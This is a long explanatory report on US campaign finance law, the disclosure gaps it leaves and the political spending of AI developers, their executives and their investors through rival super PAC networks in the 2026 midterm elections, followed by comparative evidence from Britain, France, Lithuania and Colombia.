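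| Independent spending | The spender reports the amount, the candidate and some donors | Within 48 hours at $10,000; within 24 hours at $1,000 in the last 20 days | None, but federal contractors may not spend | None |
| TV or radio issue ad that names a candidate shortly before an election | The spender reports the cost and those who gave $1,000 or more for such ads | Within 24 hours of passing $10,000 | None | None |
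| Any other issue ad | Nobody has to report to the FEC | Never | None | None |
| Lobbying | The company or its lobbying firm reports spending, bills and issues | Quarterly | None | None |

A company can get around the ban on contributions to a small extent through its own political action committee (PAC). The company pays the running costs, and its executives, staff and shareholders may each put in up to $5,000 a year. Once the PAC is large enough to qualify, it can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Foreign investors may not give to candidates or super PACs.

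"Shortly before an election" means within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Even in those periods, the sponsor of an issue ad names only some of its donors. In an example from the FEC's guide *Electioneering communications*, Clayton Meyer gives a company $15,000 for a radio ad about a senator. The ad starts on 26 October, and the company must file a form naming Meyer by the end of the next day. If Meyer had given the money for the company's general use, the company would not have to name him.

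A company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The reports it files with Congress list the bills it lobbied on, but they don't have to state which side it took. A developer could therefore endorse a safety bill publicly while privately lobbying against it, and its report would look the same as if it had lobbied for the bill.

### Why the law caps gifts but not spending

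The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). After the Watergate scandal, Congress had set two $1,000 limits, one on a person's contributions to a candidate and one on a person's independent spending for or against a candidate. The Court upheld the first and struck down the second. The justices reasoned that a contribution expresses support for a candidate, but a larger one doesn't express much more, because the candidate does the speaking. A limit on independent spending restricts the spender's own speech. The $1,000 limit would have made it a crime to buy a single quarter-page advertisement about a candidate in a big-city newspaper.

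The Court also thought that independent spending was less likely to corrupt politicians than gifts to them. A politician who receives a large gift may do the donor a favor in return. An ad is less likely to win a favor if the politician had no say in it, and a clumsy one may even hurt the politician.

*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave companies the right to spend independently on elections. Citizens United, a conservative non-profit, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Court held, five to four, that Congress could not forbid independent spending just because the spender was a corporation. It also upheld, eight to one, the rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves and report what they spent. Justice Anthony Kennedy expected shareholders to look up their company's political spending online and object if it didn't serve the company. Justice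 Clarence Thomas dissented on disclosure, citing threats and boycotts against people who had supported a California ballot measure banning same-sex marriage.

Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress could not cap gifts to a group that only spends independently. The court reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt, neither can a gift that pays for it. Such groups still had to name their donors. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision on caps, and super PACs soon formed. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2023) describes the two rulings as arguably the most fundamental changes to campaign finance law in decades.

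In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), the Court struck down the limit on how much one person could give to all candidates, parties and PACs combined, which was then $123,200 over two years. It left the limits on each gift in place. The controlling opinion also narrowed the allowed reasons for any limit. Congress may limit gifts to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, but not to prevent the influence, access or gratitude that big donors may enjoy.

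All of this assumes that independent groups are independent of campaigns. Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, notes that candidates' former staff run many super PACs and that many share consultants with campaigns. Recent FEC rulings also let super PACs and campaigns work together on canvassing. Donald Trump's 2024 campaign left much of that work in the swing states to Elon Musk's super PAC. A candidate in that position plainly knows who helped, but under *McCutcheon* even conclusive proof of the candidate's gratitude wouldn't justify a limit. Opponents of super PACs would have to show actual or apparent trading of favors, or persuade the Court to change its mind.

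### The 2026 ruling on party spending

In the most recent decision, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, the Supreme Court voted six to three on 30 June 2026 to strike down the caps on what political parties spend in coordination with candidates. The caps were $65,300 for most House races and up to about $4.1 million for a Senate seat. Parties could already spend without limit on their own. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that other rules already stop donors from using a party to get around the limit on gifts to candidates. If a donor tells the party to spend a gift on a particular candidate, the gift counts toward the donor's limit for that candidate. Parties must also publish what they receive and spend.

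Justice Elena Kagan answered that donors don't need to give instructions. An executive may give a candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election. The executive may also give $44,300 a year to a national party committee and $10,000 to each of 50 state parties, or $544,300 in all. *McCutcheon* removed the overall limit that would have stopped this. Party committees can pass money to one another freely, and the party can now use it to pay a candidate's bills. In this case, one campaign had made an ad on its own and sent the party the invoice.

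Kagan has the better account of how campaigns raise money. The majority's reply was mainly legal. It read *McCutcheon* to mean that a donor's mere expectation that the party will help a certain candidate isn't corruption. The ruling makes party gifts from AI developers' executives and investors more useful to candidates, but it doesn't directly help the companies. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't change the limits on corporate PACs or a company's freedom to give to outside groups.

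### An enforcement agency that can't enforce

Kavanaugh wrote that weak enforcement was a problem for the executive branch to fix and no reason to restrict speech. By then, the FEC had been unable to enforce anything for more than a year, because it needs at least four of its six commissioners to act. It has had fewer than four since May 2025 and now has only two. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reports that the commission can't open investigations, impose fines, write rules or give formal legal advice. In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, it closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has closed none since, and its backlog has grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year.

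The staff still collect and publish reports, so disclosure continues for everyone who files honestly, but a company that files late or not at all is less likely to be penalized. The law sometimes allows private lawsuits when the commission fails to act, but they are slow and cost money.

On 1 December 2026, a Senate committee voted to send two Republican nominees for the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to the full Senate. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, expects the Senate to confirm them. They would join two Democrats, and because enforcement takes four votes, any one of the four commissioners could block a case. Nearly a third of the pending cases are close to the five-year deadline for bringing them.

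### Companies with government contracts

Federal contractors may not contribute to candidates, parties or super PACs, or pay for independent election ads. The ban is meant to stop companies from buying contracts with campaign money. According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), it starts when the government asks for bids or opens negotiations, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is finished or the talks end. A developer that goes from one federal contract to the next may therefore be under the ban continuously.

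In mid-2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The ban on political contributions by federal contractors doesn't apply to state and local elections. It doesn't cover a contractor's officers, employees or shareholders, who may give their own money, so a developer's founder can give $50 million to a super PAC that the company itself may not fund. A contractor may also run an ordinary corporate PAC, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains.

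A company can also get around the ban by donating through a parent that doesn't hold the contracts, because the FEC treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate, according to Taft's *Contractor Campaign Contributions Post-Citizens United*. In 2012 the oil company Chevron gave $2.5 million to a Republican super PAC. A campaign group complained that Chevron was a contractor, but the FEC accepted that a subsidiary held the contracts and the parent made the donation. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, so that unit's parent could try the same argument, though it would probably have to show that the money didn't come from the contractor.

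The ban's legality is also less certain for companies than for people. A federal appeals court upheld the ban unanimously in *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), but the plaintiffs were individual contractors who wanted to give to candidates and parties. Pillsbury's *DC Circuit Upholds 44-Year-Old Ban* notes that the court did not rule on corporate contractors or on gifts to super PACs. The FEC has generally enforced the ban against both. However, Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play* reports that the agency doesn't search its own records for illegal contractor gifts and leaves that to watchdog groups. These groups can find only the gifts that appear in the records.

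### Following the money from a company to an ad

Suppose a developer that isn't a federal contractor gives $1 million directly to a super PAC. The super PAC's next regular report must list the company, the date and the amount. The super PAC then buys an ad attacking a candidate and reports within a day or two what it spent and against whom. The ad must name the super PAC but doesn't have to name its donors. A journalist can use the two reports to show that the company helped pay for the super PAC's ads, but not which ad its money paid for.

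The developer could instead give the $1 million to a 501(c)(4), a non-profit "social welfare" organization named after a section of the tax code. Such a group may spend money on elections if politics isn't its primary purpose, which many lawyers take to mean less than half of its spending. It generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and since 2020 most such groups haven't had to name them to the tax authorities either. If the group passes the $1 million to the same super PAC, which runs the same ad, this time the super PAC's report names only the non-profit, not the developer.

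Giving a super PAC money in someone else's name is a crime, so the developer may not use the non-profit as a front for its own gift. Proving that it had done so would usually take emails or a witness, and the FEC can't currently open an investigation to look for them.

A non-profit can also buy the ad itself. Until 2018 it had to name only the donors who gave money for that particular ad, and donors could easily avoid stating that purpose. A federal court then ruled that the law required much broader disclosure, and the FEC removed the old regulation (*Commission adopts interim final rule on independent expenditure reporting*, 2022). But non-profits now spend little money this way. Massoglia traced $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal elections to undisclosed sources, of which the groups reported only $43 million to the FEC as direct spending. They gave $1.3 billion to super PACs and put most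 of the rest into television and online ads. The true total is probably higher, because nobody publishes reliable figures for spending such as payments to influencers.

An online ad that names a candidate the day before an election but doesn't urge people to vote a certain way needs no report to the FEC, though the same message on the radio would need one. Meta and Google voluntarily publish archives of the political ads they sell, but they decide for themselves which ads count as political.

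Even a direct gift to a super PAC can stay undisclosed until after the election. The last report before an election covers money received up to 20 days before the vote, so a new group can raise and spend its money after that date. The Brennan Center, a think tank that favors stricter rules, describes a super PAC that spent $6.5 million in the final weeks of a 2026 Kentucky primary and did not have to name its donors until after the vote.

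The *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (Senator Whitehouse's office, 2026) would require any organization that spends more than $10,000 on elections to promptly name donors who gave it more than $10,000. Congress has rejected or ignored similar bills since 2010.

### The missing securities rule

Kennedy expected shareholders to check their company's political spending, but no SEC rule specifically requires a listed company to report it. A shareholder can search the FEC's records for the company's name, but won't find money the company gave to a non-profit or a trade association.

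In August 2011, ten law professors led by Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Robert Jackson, then at Columbia, petitioned the SEC for a rule requiring public companies to disclose their political spending. More than a million people wrote to the agency about the petition, most of them using form letters in support. The SEC put a possible rule on its agenda but removed it in 2013. In December 2015, Congress added a provision to the annual budget law that barred the SEC from spending money to finalize, issue or implement any rule on disclosing political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt groups or trade association dues. Later budget laws have repeated the provision. Jackson served as an SEC commissioner from 2018 to 2020 but could not get a rule adopted.

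*Shining Light on Corporate Political Spending* (Bebchuk and Jackson, 2013) argues that shareholders need disclosure to judge how executives spend their money on politics, because executives may favor causes that many shareholders oppose or that do nothing for the company. It adds that existing records are scattered across many agencies and miss the money that goes through intermediaries.

Opponents, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argue first that the sums are immaterial, and by the ordinary test they usually are. A political gift of $50 million would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bebchuk and Jackson reply that the SEC already requires disclosure of some things whatever their size relative to the company, such as top executives' pay and business deals above $120,000 with those executives' relatives. In both cases the concern is that the people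 running the company might serve themselves, and Bebchuk and Jackson think political spending raises the same concern.

The second objection, cost, has little force for direct gifts, since a company knows whom it has paid. Tracing how much of its trade association dues is spent on politics takes more work, and the company has to rely on the association for the figure. The Center for Political Accountability, a non-profit that campaigns for disclosure, argues in *The Supreme Court Reaffirms Its Embrace of Political Disclosure* (Columbia Law School Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that companies should want this information anyway, because they lose control of money once they give it to an outside group.

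Opponents also fear that disclosure invites retaliation. In 2010 the retailer Target gave $150,000 to a group that backed a candidate for governor of Minnesota. State law made the gift public, and customers organized a boycott over the candidate's opposition to same-sex marriage. The boycott confirmed opponents' fear, but it also supported the case for disclosure by showing that even a tiny sum could matter to shareholders. The Supreme Court has long protected members of vulnerable groups from exposure, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. The concern about retaliation seems much weaker for a company worth a trillion dollars than for an individual donor who could lose a job.

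An SEC rule of this kind would still miss much of the political money from the AI industry. It would cover Anthropic and Meta but not OpenAI while it remains private, and it would not cover personal donations by founders and investors.

Voluntary disclosure fills part of the gap. Since 2011 the Center for Political Accountability and the Zicklin Center, a business ethics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, have published the CPA-Zicklin Index, which scores large listed companies from 0 to 100. The researchers read each company's website to see what it discloses about its political spending, what policy it follows and whether its board supervises the spending. Companies earn points for openness, not for spending little, so one that gives heavily can score well if it publishes every gift.

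Shareholders can also propose that their company publish a report on its political spending. Such proposals normally don't bind the company, but some companies have agreed to disclose more after losing a vote or to avoid one. In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that for the coming season they would mostly stop reviewing companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot, which made it easier to leave them off. The vote is even less of a threat at developers controlled by their founders, such as SpaceX, where a proposal that Musk opposes would fail even if every other shareholder supported it.

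### Britain and France

Unlike American law, Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a company to get shareholders' approval before it gives more than £5,000 in a year to parties and other political organizations. The approval can last up to four years and sets a maximum amount, but it doesn't have to name the party that will get the money. Directors who donate without approval must repay the donation themselves, with interest. A company that has given more than £2,000 in a year also has to list the recipients and amounts in its annual report. Parties report large donations to the Electoral Commission, usually every quarter.

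When an American developer directly owns all of its British subsidiary, the parent casts the only shareholder vote on whether the subsidiary may make political donations, so the vote means little. The subsidiary can donate if it is registered and does business in the UK. In July 2025 the government proposed a stricter test that would require a company to show it had earned enough in Britain to cover the donation. Britain doesn't cap the size of a British company's donation, but it limits what parties and outside campaigners may spend before a general election and bans political advertising on television and radio.

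France bans company donations to parties and candidates. It had allowed them within limits for a few years, but Parliament banned them in 1995 after a series of corruption scandals. Companies also may not offer parties or candidates goods or services below their usual price, so a developer like Mistral could not give a campaign free computing power. Mistral's founders may each give up to €7,500 a year to parties and €4,600 to candidates in an election. France also caps campaign spending and repays part of it to candidates who win at least 5 percent of the vote. Moving company money to an outside group would achieve much less in France than in the United States, because French law bans political ads on television at all times and paid election advertising in the press and online for at least six months before a vote. French companies can still lobby, but they must report their lobbying in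 a public register.

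## AI developers' political money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors used most of the routes available for political money in the United States during the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts their gifts to industry-linked super PACs and non-profits at more than $180 million. Two networks with opposing aims ran most of the industry-linked election advertising, and both spent more on one New York House race than on any other.

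### The two networks

Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and one national law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network copied the design of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from FEC records.

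Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network's lead super PAC. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists $400,000 from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, and smaller gifts from employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

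| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections; Amodei, $1 million |

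With a committee for each party, the same donors can support a Democrat in Utah and a Republican in Texas. In October 2026, Leading the Future added a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favor data centers.

Both networks say they want federal rules for AI. They disagree mainly about whether those rules should replace state laws, and donors on both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. A single lenient national law would spare Andreessen Horowitz's companies the cost of complying with many different state laws. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics accuse Anthropic, too, of pushing policies that would help its business. A large developer can usually afford to comply with regulation more easily than a small rival.

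Meta concentrated on state politics. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California super PAC and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* notes that this money falls outside the FEC's totals because committees active only in state elections report to the states. By June, the unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees, in Texas and Illinois. It described the two large committees as dormant.

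Guardrails Alliance is a smaller super PAC that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry. Some OpenAI employees announced in July that they planned to give it a combined total of over $200,000.

### Promised, raised and spent

Published figures for these groups differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they mix what donors have promised, what they have paid and what the groups have spent. Innovation Council Action, a non-profit that supports President Trump's AI policies, announced in March 2026 that it had $100 million. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending by the group.

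Leading the Future also announced more money than it reported in its filings. In April 2026 it claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In its official first-quarter report, Leading the Future (2026) stated that its lead committee began the year with $39.3 million, received $25.2 million, spent $13.4 million and ended March with $51.1 million.

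| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raised, by the network's own account | Over $140 million by April | Over $80 million by June |
| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | At least $28 million |
| Spent directly on federal candidates, from filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million by 22 October |
| Total spending reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own account |

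The $140 million may include unpaid pledges and gifts to Build American AI, which publishes no donor list. Koltai says FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. But the dated gifts from those donors in Citation Needed's tracker total $75 million, so the $125 million figure is probably wrong.

The spending figures are more consistent. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million. That leaves $23.3 million for Public First, the same amount that Citation Needed had counted for all of Public First's direct spending by 22 October. Public First therefore seems to have spent almost nothing directly on candidates between the primaries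 and late October. Leading the Future's final total was $37.3 million, so it spent about $10 million on the general election, which agrees with a separate count by WIRED.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a larger total of $79 million from White's tracker. That total covers all AI super PACs and 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's own figure of $63 million is the hardest to check, and is about $40 million more than the filings showed in late October. Some of the difference may be last-minute spending. The rest could include state races and issue advertising, most of which never appears in FEC records.

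The networks also account for only part of their donors' political giving. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, put more than $445 million into the election. That is more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races, but counts of AI money leave it out. Musk also has interests in rockets, cars and politics, and nobody can say how much of that money he gave because of AI.

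### The primary in New York

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him through Think Big.

The attack ads were mainly about issues other than AI. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* describes one that highlighted Bores's past job at Palantir, a data company that supplies technology to the federal immigration agency. Current and former Palantir employees called the ad highly deceptive because the company had been much less involved in immigration enforcement when Bores worked there. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's backers, so a voter who disliked Palantir might have reacted differently on learning who had paid for the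 ad.

Public First spent more than its rival. The group and the press put its support for Bores at about $15 million, while Citation Needed's tracker shows $13.2 million in reported spending. The lower figure fits Sledge's finding that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Public First may have counted costs that the FEC does not.

The super PAC DREAM NYC also helped Bores, and it was close enough to his campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

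Bores, who co-wrote a state AI law, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and held similar views on it. Leading the Future had worked to defeat Bores, but outside money doesn't explain the result well, since more of it supported him than opposed him. The attack ads may still have cost him votes, but there is no good way to tell how many without polling from a race with no such ads.

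The network may also have wanted to influence legislators elsewhere. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said it sought to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. A state senator who read about the $8 million might quietly drop a bill, and that effect would not show up in election results. But the senator would also have read that Bores attracted at least $13 million in support. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

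### The November results

Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters' anger about AI data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. These win rates don't measure the effect of the spending, because a group that supports only candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning will win about 95 percent of its races even if its ads persuade nobody. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

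The network did worse when it took risks. In the general election, it spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future spent about $5 million on her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline," and Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Two Republican House candidates, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each.

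The Republicans Public First backed also did badly, but its Democrats did better. The winners included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written major state laws on AI. Guardrails Alliance spent at least $1 million opposing Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and both lost.

A national swing to the Democrats would produce much the same pattern even if these groups spent nothing, because it would hurt Republicans whom either network supported and help Democrats like Rutinel. The results therefore can't show how many votes the money changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but he was relying on the same kind of evidence.

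Winning candidates don't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats it helped most, has called for federal guardrails. The donors may still benefit. A bill must pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a few friendly legislators can weaken or stop it, even if they could never pass one of their own.

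### What voters could not see

Public First campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, but it keeps more of its own donors secret than its opponent does. By Koltai's figures, its non-profit, Public First Action, passed $24.3 million to the network's three super PACs. The lead super PAC's other donors, whose names are public, gave it about $3.9 million. More than four fifths of the super PACs' money therefore seems to have come through the non-profit.

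Anthropic announced its own gifts to Public First Action and barred the group from using them to influence federal elections. If the group complied, the $24.3 million came from other donors, few of whom the public can identify. The condition matters less than it may appear to, because gifts for other work can free up money for elections. Suppose a group needs $20 million for research and education and $20 million for elections, and has one donor willing to pay for either. If a second donor pays for the research and education, the first donor's money can go to elections. Non-election spending also helps the group stay within the tax law's limit on political activity.

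Leading the Future's main super PACs name their donors, which Transformer credits them for. Its non-profit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors, though in the spring of 2026 Transformer found no sign that it was passing money to super PACs. The network was less open about where its money went.

Super PACs must report their payees as well as their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes a complaint the watchdog filed with the FEC in May 2026. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg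 Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

By late October, the Leading the Future super PAC network had sent more than $30 million, most of its campaign spending up to then, through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's reporting. A watchdog alleges that these companies exist only on paper and pay other firms to make the network's ads. The super PACs deny breaking the law, and the FEC has not had enough commissioners to investigate.

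This arrangement hides the advertising firms and consultants, not the donors. Some of these firms and consultants may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, or to avoid angering clients in one party by working for the other. But a consultant who works for both a super PAC and a candidate is often the first clue that the two have illegally coordinated their ads. Outsiders can't look for shared consultants if the only name on the report belongs to a company with no website and no other known clients.

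Building the Future kept its donors' names out of the record by starting late. It began running ads in mid-October and spent $2.51 million on Graham. On 1 December, four weeks after the vote, Transformer's tracker still showed no income for the group because the latest available figures ran only to 30 September. Voters could learn from the press that it belonged to Leading the Future's network, but they could not look up its donors.

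Even a voter who knew all the donors might not have realized that an ad was connected to AI. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. An ad from Think Big praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA," Trump's political movement, while one from American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Leading the Future funded both ads. In Texas, Public First's committees likewise supported a Republican with ads that sounded friendly to Trump and a Democrat with ads that sounded hostile to him.

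An ad about immigration gives voters no reason to look up the donor's views on AI, so disclosing the donor's name helps them less than it would if the ad were about AI. Campaign professionals defend such ads by saying that ads work better when they discuss what voters already care about.

### Lobbying

Developers spend much less on lobbying than their executives and investors spend on elections. Tech Oversight Project lists the following sums for the first quarter of 2026, citing the non-profit Issue One.

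| Company | Federal lobbying, January to March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet | $4.1 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million |
| X, the social network that belongs to xAI | $190,000 |

Meta and Alphabet also lobby on many other subjects, such as privacy and competition law, so their totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are easier to compare because AI is their whole business. Anthropic spent 60 percent more than OpenAI. If it continued at the same pace, it would spend $6.4 million on lobbying in a year, about a sixth of what it gave to Public First Action.

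### Whose money is it?

The Brockmans' $25 million gift became public because the couple gave it to a super PAC, which had to name them. A law requiring OpenAI to publish its political gifts would not have revealed it. Greg Brockman said he gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI stated in June that no outside political group represented its views.

A disclosure duty that applied only to companies would therefore give a lopsided picture. It would show Anthropic giving $40 million to a political non-profit and OpenAI giving nothing to Leading the Future, although OpenAI's president was one of that network's largest donors. It would also leave out Amodei's $1 million to Public First. The distinction between a company and a separate donor can also be slight. Perplexity, an AI search company, may not spend on federal elections because it has government contracts, but according to Transformer,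 a technically separate entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

Counting every employee's gift as the company's would be no better, because OpenAI's staff gave money to groups that oppose Leading the Future, and OpenAI would appear to support both sides. A rule could instead require gifts by directors and top executives to be listed separately from the company's own. These people have the most influence over a developer's policies and often the most to gain from its success, but their gifts may still reflect private beliefs that the company doesn't share.

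Brockman's case also suggests that employees can influence such gifts once they know about them. Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, relays reports that OpenAI employees criticized the first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time." The public found out only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported the message.

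*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, as does Guardrails Alliance, which had an interest in claiming a victory. Brockman's words are better evidence of the staff's influence, because he mentioned the effect on his colleagues when he announced the decision to them.

Brockman may have had other reasons for the delay. The second payment was due by the end of March and was already late when New York voted in June, so the anger over Bores can't fully explain it. In May Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave him a reason to avoid controversy. The White House reportedly disliked Leading the Future because it supported Democrats as well as Republicans, which could have mattered to Brockman and his wife, who gave mostly to Republicans.

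The cancelled gift probably made little difference to the campaign, because Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

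## Do donation limits and political disclosure change behaviour?

The 2026 results can't show what the AI industry's money achieved. Places that changed their rules on political money provide better evidence, because the changes affected some donors and candidates more than others. Limits and disclosure need separate evidence, since either could work where the other fails.

### Company donations and public contracts in Lithuania

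In December 2011 Lithuania's parliament banned companies from giving money to parties and campaigns, and the ban took effect less than four weeks later. Until then, private donations, almost all from companies, had supplied 43 percent of the six largest parties' money. In *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, Baltrunaite (2017) tested whether the donors had been getting government contracts in return. She matched the list of company donors to about 600,000 bids for contracts between 2008 and 2013, then compared donors with other bidders before and after the ban.

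Before the ban, donors won more often than other companies bidding for similar work. Afterwards their chance of winning fell by 4.8 percentage points relative to the others, which is about a ninth of the average bidder's 43 percent chance.

The most likely explanation is that officials leaked rivals' bids to donors. In most Lithuanian tenders, each company submits a sealed bid and the lowest price wins. Suppose a company could do a job for €70,000 and its only rival has bid €100,000. Without knowing the rival's bid, the company might bid €85,000 to be safe. If an official reveals it, the company can bid €99,000 and still win. Such leaks would explain why donors won by narrow margins unusually often before the ban and lowered their bids after it.

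Baltrunaite estimates that these favors had cost the country almost 1 percent of GDP. She multiplied public purchasing's share of the economy (14 percent) by the donors' share of contracts (29 percent) and the fall in their prices after the ban (24 percent). The estimate is very rough, partly because the donors' share of contracts may differ from their share of the money spent.

The main weakness is that the same law also halved the maximum individual donation and introduced state funding for parties, so some of the effect may come from parties needing private money less. The parliamentary election in October 2012 could also have contributed, but donors' success had begun to fall months earlier, and it fell for donors to opposition parties as well as governing ones.

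### Higher limits in Colombia

Colombia caps the total donations that a candidate for mayor may collect, and the cap depends on the number of registered voters. In 2011 it was 58 million pesos (about $17,000) in municipalities with just under 25,000 voters and 110 million pesos (about $32,000) in those with 25,000 or slightly more. A town with 24,900 voters probably differs little from one with 25,100, except in its cap. *Do Campaign Contribution Limits Curb the Influence of Money in Politics?* (Gulzar, Rueda and Ruiz, 2020) compares towns just below the threshold with towns just above it, a method economists call regression discontinuity.

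Under the higher cap, each donor to the winning candidate received about 3.3 more public contracts, and donors' contracts were 7.4 percentage points more likely to run over budget. The extra campaign money came from the biggest donors, while other donors gave about the same under either cap. A top donor's share of the winner's campaign funds was 13 percentage points higher. The researchers suggest that a mayor feels more obliged to someone who paid for a large part of the campaign. In the town of Amalfi, one donor gave the future mayor $3,000 and later signed 86 contracts worth more than half a million dollars, only five of which went through competitive bidding.

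The estimate of 3.3 contracts is imprecise. It is based on 457 donors, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from less than one extra contract to about six.

Hidden donations could also distort the result. If campaigns in towns with the lower cap left big donors off their reports, the study would miss those donors' contracts, and the lower cap would look more effective than it was. Gulzar and colleagues checked for this, for example by looking at where donation records were missing, and concluded that it did not explain their result.

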